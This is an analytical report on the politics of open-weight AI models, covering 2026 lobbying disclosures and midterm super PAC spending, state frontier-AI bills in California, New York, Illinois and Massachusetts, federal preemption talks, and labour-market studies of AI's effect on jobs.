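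For January to March, Nvidia (2026) declared $1.29 million in lobbying expenses and five in-house lobbyists. It named the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, which all concern who may obtain or use advanced chips. Under its other headings, from energy to defence, Nvidia listed only broad subjects such as "artificial intelligence" and said no specific bill was involved. Such a heading could hide lobbying on open models. But if Nvidia had thought in early 2026 that a bill threatened open models, it would have had to name that bill.

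Other companies' lobbying topics fit the same pattern. Axios reported that in the second quarter OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, while Meta concentrated on children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy. The reporter chose these topics from longer lists, and they predate the July letters. Hired lobbyists can be even less specific, as when one of Meta's reported its trade work to the U.S. Senate with the words "No specific legislation".

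### Who pays to speak for small firms

Olson's theory implies that small start-ups will rarely pay for a lobby but may get one from somebody with a larger stake, which is roughly what has happened. Andreessen Horowitz popularised the phrase "Little Tech" in 2024, and in 2025 it joined Y Combinator in launching the American Innovators Network, which lobbies on state AI bills. These investors organised in the name of small firms before the Little Tech Association's July letters, which Constantin called the first time that Silicon Valley's small firms had organised against its giants.

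Andreessen Horowitz spends an unusual amount on lobbying for an investor. The American Bazaar reported in 2025 that it had spent $1.49 million on federal lobbying so far that year, more than the $1.40 million spent by the National Venture Capital Association, which represents the whole industry. Sequoia Capital, another investment firm, had spent $120,000. The Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen* reports that Andreessen Horowitz spent $660,000 lobbying on AI, digital assets and other issues in the first quarter of 2026. It paid $120,000 to an outside lobbying firm in the same quarter.

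Funding from an investor doesn't prove that a group misrepresents small firms. Investors and small firms usually want the same thing on open models, since a start-up that pays less for AI is worth more to its shareholders. A question on which they might disagree is therefore a better test of whose interests the group puts first than a dispute over banning Chinese models.

Start-ups and their investors can have different interests in how large developers are regulated. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI, and its founders have paid for a campaign against Alex Bores, a New York politician who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, which applies only to very large AI developers. Such a law poses little direct threat to a ten-person start-up, but an investor in a leading lab has a good deal to lose from it. Start-ups might still oppose the law because they hope to grow, or because they think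 large developers would release fewer models under it. But investors more obviously benefit from opposing it, and "Little Tech" here seems to describe the firms whose testimony is most persuasive.

It is less clear whether Andreessen Horowitz is behind the Little Tech Association, and the name alone does not show that it is. In its letters, the association asked for targeted safeguards and criticised Anthropic and OpenAI. It would be odd for OpenAI's investors to pay for this. Y Combinator signed, but so did Proton, which has its own customers to protect and no start-up portfolio.

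### Campaign groups in the 2026 midterms

American companies may not give money directly to candidates for Congress. But since 2010 they have been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that can spend any amount on elections as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but some non-profit groups that spend on elections do not have to, so critics call their funds dark money.

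Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few wealthy individuals had given over $180 million to groups of both kinds before the November 2026 midterm elections. In April, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) had already counted over $190 million for super PACs. Its total is probably higher because it includes the wider technology industry. Both sums are far larger than the lobbying totals. Dulani's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* (2026) called the spending by AI and cryptocurrency firms a record.

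Leading the Future, the best-known of the industry's groups, raised $50.8 million in 2025 together with its affiliates. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million, together about half the total. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also major donors. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that the April filing showed another $25 million from the two men, which left the group with over $51 million in hand.

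These donors do not share an obvious interest in open models. Andreessen Horowitz told the government in 2024 to be wary of claims that open models are dangerous, while Brockman's company earns its money from closed ones. They do share an opposition to the growing number of state AI laws. Such a coalition has good reason to avoid the question of open weights, which might divide its donors.

Meta set up its own groups. Issue One reported in 2025 that the company had pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two of them, one for California and one called the American Technology Excellence Project. Both focused on state politics, where legislators were writing rules on AI and on children's use of technology. Meta was also facing lawsuits over harm to children, so it would have had reason to spend heavily on state politics even if it had never published a model.

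On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is more than five times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. The group wants developers to be transparent about risks, opposes a federal law that would override state rules without a strong replacement, and supports controls on chip exports. Anthropic's donation is a large exception to the pattern described by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

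The two camps backed opposite sides in the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Bores was a candidate. Leading the Future made him its first target and promised a multimillion-dollar campaign against him, while a super PAC linked to Public First spent money supporting him. The bill that made Bores a target dealt with the safety duties of the largest developers, so the contest was not a fight between open and closed AI, even though Andreessen's money was on one side and Anthropic's on the other. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software helps the immigration authorities find people to deport.

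Neither camp seems to have featured open release in its advertising, though a local advertisement on the subject may have gone unnoticed. Early Public First advertisements praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's safety online and Senator Pete Ricketts's work on keeping American chips from China. The groups chose subjects that voters already cared about, and few voters have an opinion on whether a developer should publish its weights.

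### Whether the money changed anything

No study appears to measure the effect of AI lobbying on government decisions. The closest work counts lobbyists. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) searched five years of disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles and found about 3,570 people lobbying on these subjects in 2025. This shows how fast such lobbying has spread, but a lobbyist for a robotaxi company counts as much as one for Anthropic, and Public Citizen did not compare what lobbyists asked for with what they got.

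The effect of this spending is hard to measure because companies spend most where they already expect a fight. If lobbying rises before a bill fails, the lobbying may have caused the failure, or it may have risen because the bill was contested and likely to fail anyway. Election results are also hard to interpret. If a group backs 20 candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning, about 18 will win even if its advertisements persuade nobody. Bores's primary was crowded with well-known candidates, so neither a win nor a loss for him could show what effect the money had.

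A convincing study of lobbying's effect would need cases that were alike except for the lobbying, such as similar state bills, only some of which drew the industry's attention. It would also have to compare successive drafts, since lobbyists often get a clause changed without defeating the bill. A match between what groups asked for and what an agency decided is not enough evidence of influence, as the NTIA's 2024 recommendation on open models showed.

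Spending totals don't capture influence through personal access. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm's chief lobbyist first when they consider moves affecting AI. Issue One lists Marc Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the members of a White House advisory council on AI. Huang could argue for open models there without adding to Nvidia's lobbying spending. Microsoft spends more than twice as much as Nvidia on lobbying, but that doesn't mean it cares twice as much about open weights.

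### How little of the money can be tied to open models

Spending shows how much a company wants from government overall. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI clearly want more than they did in 2024, but most of the subjects they list have nothing to do with open release. POGO, citing the American Action Forum, counts at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. An AI company might lobby on dozens of them, as well as on government contracts, electricity and copyright.

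Totals for the whole economy are even harder to interpret. Truthout, using figures from the research group OpenSecrets, reports that health, finance, insurance and property companies that lobbied on AI spent $503 million on lobbying of all kinds in 2025. Much of that went to older subjects such as hospital payments and bank rules, and AI was only one of the issues they lobbied on. Some newcomers hire lobbyists to help them sell AI tools to government agencies rather than to influence AI law. A Bloomberg Law article reposted by Mehlman Consulting describes start-ups, universities and non-profits doing this.

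The records rule out a large federal campaign by Anthropic against open weights in the first half of 2026, because the company would have had to describe it. It reported lobbying on chips, distillation and its own dealings with the government. Nvidia's filing for the first quarter likewise shows no sign of a campaign for open models, four months before the company led one in public. At least until July, companies on both sides seem to have cared more about who could buy chips than about open models.

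## State bills in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

State bills show more clearly than federal lobbying reports which side a company took. Since 2024, legislators in four states have drafted rules for the developers of the largest AI models, and some drafts would have made developers responsible for what other people did with their published weights. California's legislative staff list the groups that support and oppose each bill, so each position is tied to a specific text.

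### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature debated in 2024. Campaign groups sponsored it, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that this computing threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model of the time.

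Developers of such models would have had to write a safety protocol before training, test the model before release and hire an outside auditor every year. The tests would have had to check whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. These duties would have applied to both open and closed models, but some would have been much harder to meet for a developer who publishes weights.

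One was the duty to be able to shut the model down, since no developer can switch off downloaded copies. An early version covered copies held by the developer or a cloud company, and exempted those obtained under a standard public licence. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exemption was hard to interpret. In June 2024 the committee limited the duty to copies that the developer controls, and assured the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no kill switch. Cloud companies kept a separate duty to be able to shut down the machines of any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, even if those machines were running a model the customer had downloaded.

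The bill also made developers responsible for derivatives of their models. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computing power. Developers had to test what derivatives might do, explain how the tests allowed for later changes, and take reasonable care to add safeguards that would stop derivatives from causing critical harm. They could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. Unlike the shutdown duty, this ban applied whether or not the developer controlled the copy.

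The committee itself doubted that a developer could vouch for altered copies. Under its amendments, the original developer stayed responsible until somebody fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model. But OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

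### How the amendments changed it

Wiener amended the bill again in August 2024. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explains the changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. The table tracks the provisions that mattered most to open release.

| | Before the June hearing | After the June amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the developer must be able to shut down | Those held by the developer or a cloud company, except under standard public licences | Derivatives the developer controls | The model and derivatives the developer controls |
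| When a fine-tuner takes over responsibility | After using more than 25% of the original computing power | After using 3 × 10^25 operations | After using 3 × 10^25 operations and spending over $10 million |
| Standard the developer must meet | Reasonable assurance of safety | Reasonable assurance of safety | Reasonable care |

The change to "reasonable care" brought the bill closer to ordinary negligence law, under which a court asks what a sensible person would have done. The August amendments also removed criminal penalties for false statements and allowed fines only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Calvin adds that a developer would be liable for harm from a modified version of its model only if the original had materially enabled that harm. If the attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch, the developer would not be liable.

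Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing power to train a model, then publishes the weights. A stranger spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy on data about dangerous viruses, and the altered model helps someone carry out an attack. As the sponsors read the bill, the stranger would not count as a developer. The state attorney general could sue the original developer, but would have to show that it had failed to take reasonable care and that its model had materially enabled the attack. The fine could reach 10% of the computing cost ($15 million) for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and the attorney general could also seek damages. If the stranger had spent $50 million on fine-tuning that used 3 × 10^25 operations, the stranger would have become the responsible developer.

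The final wording did not quite match this reading. Taken literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court would have had to decide what the legislature meant.

### Who lined up for and against it

In June the committee listed 39 supporters and 19 opponents, plus two groups that would support the bill if amended and two that opposed it unless amended. Most supporters were AI safety organisations and small technology companies, joined by a few others such as the Californian branch of the Service Employees International Union. The opponents were almost all trade and business associations, including the technology industry groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress as well as associations of fuel retailers and land title companies. None of the big AI developers was on either list.

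The companies stated their positions later. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that a second committee's analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless amended, and Meta as having "concerns". It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to trade groups fighting the bill, although members don't always agree with their association. Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders warned in a letter that vague language could "kill California tech" (Local News Matters, 2024). According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which have a more direct interest in open models, told Wiener that the definitions were still vague and the computing thresholds would soon be obsolete. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon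 Musk.

In an August letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), OpenAI said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047, which counts against the prediction that closed-model labs will back limits that bind open models more tightly than their own. The bill would have bound open models more tightly, but it would also have exposed the closed labs to audits and lawsuits, and they seem to have cared more about that than about the trouble it would cause Meta.

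The August amendments did not satisfy the bill's main opponents. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024), a business coalition told legislators that the bill still prevented developers from open-sourcing large models. It compared the rule to making an engine's designer liable for any dangerous car that someone later built around it. The comparison overstated the bill, which did not make developers automatically liable. The coalition also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out misuse by others. The bill banned only "unreasonable" risks, but no court had said how much risk that allowed.

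Chamber of Progress argued that the bill's lighter treatment of models built on existing ones would discourage new developers and entrench the largest. Both complaints came from opponents of the bill, and addressing one would have made the other worse.

### The veto

The Senate had first passed the bill 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved it the next day. CalMatters (2024) reports that Meta then restated its opposition. Both camps had circulated polls that favoured their own side. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September.

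In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of danger. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions. He said California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

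Newsom did not mention open source, published weights or derivatives, and gave no sign that arguments about them influenced him. His main objection could have led to a rule that was worse for open release. Many small, specialised models are open, and a law that covered every dangerous model regardless of cost would apply to developers whom SB 1047 did not cover.

### SB 53

Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state require more transparency from developers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it much narrower than SB 1047. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserved its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but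 the law doesn't set a required level of safety for models.

Publishing weights counts as "deploying" a model under SB 53, because the definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The developer must therefore publish a report on the model's intended uses, and any restrictions on them, by the time of release. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not forbid risky releases or require shutdowns. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, but one kind, unauthorised access or changes to weights that lead to death or injury, can hardly apply when anyone may download and change the weights.

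Legislators narrowed SB 53 several times to meet objections. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. By comparison, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing power.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed 48 supporters and eight opponents of the bill in September. All eight opponents were trade or business groups, and none was a developer of open models. Anthropic supported the bill. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, the Assembly passed it 45 to 7, and it took effect in January 2026. The lists may be out of date, since the committee warned that some groups had not had time to respond to the latest changes. But the opponents changed little as the bill shrank, and a July analysis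 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named the same leading ones.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that the original version banned the release of a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban resembled the one in SB 1047 and prompted the same arguments about open source.

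The AI Alliance, an association that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, wrote to legislative leaders on behalf of the open-source community, warning that the bill would weaken New York as a hub for AI (AI Alliance, 2025). In its summary of the letter, the association argued that the bill would in effect block the release of frontier open-source models and make developers liable for uses they could not control. The Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to liability for third parties and to a rule against liability waivers, saying that both threatened open-source AI in particular (CCIA, 2025). The second complaint had some force, because open licences normally disclaim all liability.

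Investors made similar arguments. A letter from venture capital firms, reproduced in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, warned of disproportionate harm to open-source development. The investor-backed American Innovators Network argued that the RAISE Act and other New York bills would restrict open source and help big technology companies, according to City & State New York (2025). The network had spent between $117,000 and $130,000 on Google and Facebook advertisements by early August, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Yet the big companies also opposed the bill. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

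Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law and drops the ban on risky releases. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators also copied 12 lines from California's law that limit incident reports to cases where people have already suffered harm or large losses.

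New York did add a provision that directly concerns published weights. If someone else has modified a model, the developer's incident report may explain the limits of what the developer knows about it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes this provision from the agreement under which Hochul signed the act. SB 1047 had treated a developer's lack of control over modified copies as a risk to weigh before release, whereas New York accepts it as a reason for an incomplete report. The state's financial regulator can write further rules under the act, so the duties may grow.

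### Illinois and Massachusetts

In Illinois and Massachusetts, the main dispute was between two closed-model labs. Munis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI catastrophes. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability. The governor instead signed SB 315 in July 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws but also requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, which no state had required before.

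According to Terms.Law (2026), Anthropic wants each state to go further than the last, while OpenAI wants the states to settle on one standard without waiting for Congress. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, then stronger bills elsewhere, including the Illinois audit law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, calls his company's approach "reverse federalism". A single modest standard would be cheaper for OpenAI to follow. Anthropic's reasons for wanting stricter rules are less obvious, since it would have to obey them too, but it may expect its rivals to find compliance harder.

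The Massachusetts rules are part of an economic development bill. Axios reported in July that Anthropic had endorsed a version that would require independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, require public reports on the results, and allow the attorney general to sue. OpenAI endorsed a version with none of these provisions. By September the proposed interval had fallen to four months, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI had written to legislators asking them to copy Illinois's approach. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* lists Google as another opponent. The Senate had passed its version, and a committee of both chambers still had to decide whether to keep the testing rule.

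Regular testing would help less with open models, since their developers cannot fix or withdraw downloaded copies. The results would still help a bank that wants to know what attackers can do.

### The bills side by side

| Bill | What it asks of a large developer that publishes weights | Who fought over it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Test for harm from altered copies; no release if the risk is unreasonable; yearly audits | IBM, Google, Meta, OpenAI and trade groups opposed it or raised concerns; safety groups supported it | Vetoed, September 2024 |
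| California SB 53 | Publish a risk framework and a report with each release; report serious incidents | Trade groups against; Anthropic, unions and safety groups for | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | No release if the risk is unreasonable | AI Alliance, investors and trade groups against | Signed in December 2025 on condition of a rewrite |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Much the same as SB 53, with allowance for altered copies | The rewrite followed objections from industry and the governor | Takes effect January 2027 |
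| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Anthropic for; OpenAI had backed a liability bill, then held up SB 315 as a model | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Massachusetts, version Anthropic backed | Outside tests every four to six months; lawsuits by the attorney general | OpenAI and Google against; Anthropic and safety groups for | Undecided in September 2026 |
| Massachusetts, version OpenAI backed | Safety rules without those tests or lawsuits | OpenAI for; Anthropic wanted more | Undecided in September 2026 |

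### Did the open-model side stop objecting?

Organisations with a stake in open models objected to both bills that banned risky releases. They largely disappeared from the debate after legislators dropped the bans. No open-model developer registered against SB 53, and the fight in Massachusetts is among companies whose best models are closed. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that would have supported SB 1047 only if amended, supported SB 53 outright.

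The timing makes this pattern more convincing. The AI Alliance wrote against the RAISE Act in June 2025, two weeks after California's Senate passed SB 53, but it does not appear among SB 53's registered opponents. If open-model developers had simply grown more relaxed about regulation between 2024 and 2025, they would have been more relaxed about New York's bill too.

But besides treating altered copies differently, SB 53 had much smaller fines and no audits, and most of its duties fell only on companies with over $500 million in revenue. That threshold exempts most start-ups and non-profits that publish weights. Meta is far above it but may have decided that the remaining paperwork was not worth a fight. Legislators made all these changes together, so the record cannot show how much each one mattered.

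SB 1047's amendments narrowed the rules on altered copies but kept the ban on risky releases, and the business coalition remained firmly opposed. The release ban may always have been the real obstacle to open release, or the coalition may have used open source as one argument against a bill that its members disliked for other reasons. The second explanation seems likely for much of the list, since associations of fuel retailers and land title companies have no evident interest in published weights. It is less likely for Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

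Opponents may also have moved their effort elsewhere. While legislators were weakening the RAISE Act, investors were putting tens of millions of dollars into election groups, including one that later campaigned against the act's sponsor. They were also lobbying for a federal law that would override state laws. A company that expects the federal government to override a state law has less reason to register its opposition.

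### What the states want for themselves

State governments have secrets to protect and compete for companies. Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The bans protect the states' own data from an app whose operator is in China, but they do not stop companies in those states from downloading DeepSeek's weights. They barely inconvenienced state agencies, which could use other chatbots, and did not hurt local developers. Hochul's government therefore found it easy to ban a Chinese app. Ten months later, Hochul insisted on softening a law that would have bound American companies.

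California has the most to lose from driving AI companies away. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state, and Google had warned legislators that SB 1047 would make California one of the least favourable places to develop AI. If a safety law works, people everywhere benefit, but the state that passes it bears most of any loss of jobs and taxes. This suggests that states with fewer large labs would have the strictest rules. Illinois and Massachusetts have gone further than California or tried to, but New York, which also has fewer large labs, did not.

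States also try to make companies want to stay. Both of Wiener's bills proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which could help people who train and study open models. Massachusetts put its AI rules into a bill meant to promote economic growth. Anthropic paid for a July poll there, MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), which appealed to the state's ambition to lead on safety rules.

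### Preemption

Congress can pass a law that overrides state AI laws, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. Eight days later, according to Alston & Bird, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue states or withhold money from them, but it cannot by itself repeal a state law.

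Wiener and his allies oppose a federal law that cancels state rules and puts little in their place, but they do not object to every federal law. SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it, and Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal safety law that replaced it. SB 53 prevents California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and California justified this with the same concern about conflicting rules that companies raise.

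In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes its main terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Any bill the current Congress does not pass will lapse when the new one takes office in January 2027.

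Such a law could restrict open release much more than the state laws it replaced. California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish documents, and none now bans the release of a risky model. A federal agency with the power to block releases would probably use it more readily against open weights, because it could not correct a mistake after release. Developers of open models who support preemption to escape state rules might therefore end up with the kind of release ban they fought in California and New York.

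Hashim argues in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that the industry weakened its position by waiting. Each new state law gives safety advocates more to bargain with in Washington, and opponents of regulation may have turned down their best deal a year earlier. Hashim supports regulation and has reason to encourage the other side to settle, but the progression from transparency reports in California to audits in Illinois and proposed testing in Massachusetts fits the argument.

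### What a position on a bill reveals

A position on a bill shows an organization's interests more precisely than a signature on the July 2026 letter about open weights. OpenAI endorsed one Massachusetts text and opposed another, and the differences between them show that it objected to regular outside tests and to lawsuits by the attorney general. A group that registers as "opposed unless amended" tells legislators that changes could end its opposition, and the amendments it requests show what it wants most.

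Such positions are still incomplete evidence. A company can let its trade association oppose a bill on its behalf, as several did in California, and the lists don't show how hard each group worked. The positions are also weak evidence about the rest of the country, because all four states lean Democratic and their legislators may be more willing than others to regulate large companies. The 99–1 vote in the US Senate suggests that Republicans will also defend the states' right to make their own AI laws, but not that a Republican legislature would pass a law like SB 1047.

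## Labour-market studies and union positions: where workers stand

Unions in California supported both of Scott Wiener's AI safety bills, only one of which would have restricted open release. Their members' stake in published weights depends on how AI affects jobs and pay, and on whether open models affect them differently from closed ones. Economists have studied AI's effect on jobs intensively since 2025, but they have hardly ever compared the two kinds of model.

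### Jobs and pay

The effects are largest for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could take over or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no such gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay did not adjust.

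Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this gap without claiming that AI caused all of it. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that similar relative declines appeared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides stronger evidence of causation. It covers 5,414 large firms that already stored their code on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform, when it launched the programming assistant GitHub Copilot for businesses in January 2023. Large firms find it easiest to buy new software when an existing contract comes up for review, and GitHub had set the review dates before Copilot existed. Firms with early reviews were 20 percentage points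 more likely to have Copilot a year later than firms still waiting. The dates were unrelated to firms' hiring plans, so a difference in hiring between the two groups probably came from Copilot.

Among firms that adopted because of a review, technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Layoffs did not increase. Raymond and Dillon caution that rejected applicants may have found work at smaller firms, so total employment could have fallen much less. Dillon works for Microsoft, but the result does not reflect well on its product.

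Other studies find little change. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. Their *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* reports that any average effect on earnings or recorded hours was below 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) does find fewer young workers in exposed jobs, but mostly in customer service and office work rather than technical occupations.

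A study that finds no effect may be too imprecise to detect one. American workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend using AI. If employers turned all of that saving into job cuts, each hour of AI use would remove roughly 0.36 hours of employment. Meng and Chen recalculated a well-known comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, and found that its margin of error extends to a loss of 0.39 hours. The comparison is therefore compatible both with no job losses and with employers having turned all the saved time into job cuts.

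Together, the studies suggest that AI has reduced entry-level hiring at firms that use it heavily, but there is little sign so far of lower pay or widespread layoffs. Most of the data end before or soon after AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, came into wide use.

### Do open models affect jobs differently?

Copilot first ran on a closed OpenAI model, and general measures of exposure do not distinguish between models. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) does distinguish between them. It combines records of about two quadrillion tokens from the marketplace OpenRouter with 34.8 million American job adverts from listed companies.

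Borri and colleagues measured a firm's exposure using its share returns. For each firm, they fitted *r* = *a* + *bF* + *cM* over 26 weeks, where *r* is the firm's weekly share return, *M* is the return of the whole market and *F* is the week's growth in tokens that agents used. A high *b* means that investors tended to bid up the firm's shares when agent use grew quickly. The researchers then checked whether firms with a high *b* went on to advertise fewer jobs.

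After Anthropic released a much more capable version of its programming agent, Claude Code, in September 2025, firms one standard deviation higher on this measure advertised 4.7% fewer jobs over six months than otherwise similar firms. The decline was in non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not fall. When Borri and colleagues calculated *F* separately for open-weight and closed models, exposure to agents running on open-weight models predicted little about job adverts, and the link came mainly from closed models.

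This doesn't show that open models are harmless to workers. OpenRouter's records miss companies, such as Airbnb, that run open models themselves. Investors may also react more to news from the leading closed labs than to the quiet adoption of a free model. Open models trail closed ones by some months, so any effect on hiring could arrive later. Nor does this show that removing open models would leave jobs unchanged, because their low prices may be part of the reason firms can afford closed ones.

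Another method is to compare what happens around the dates of open and closed releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) did this for bond yields, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large difference between the two. The method would be even harder to apply to hiring, because employers take months to change their plans.

### Cheaper AI and bargaining power

Publishing model weights could affect workers by making AI cheaper and so speeding its adoption. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2025) predicted that DeepSeek's open licence would spread AI applications through the economy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that use of both open and closed models on OpenRouter rose sharply after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. But the market was already growing fast, so R1 may have caused only part of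 the rise.

Faster adoption can help or harm workers, depending on how AI is used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. A model's licence doesn't determine which use an employer chooses.

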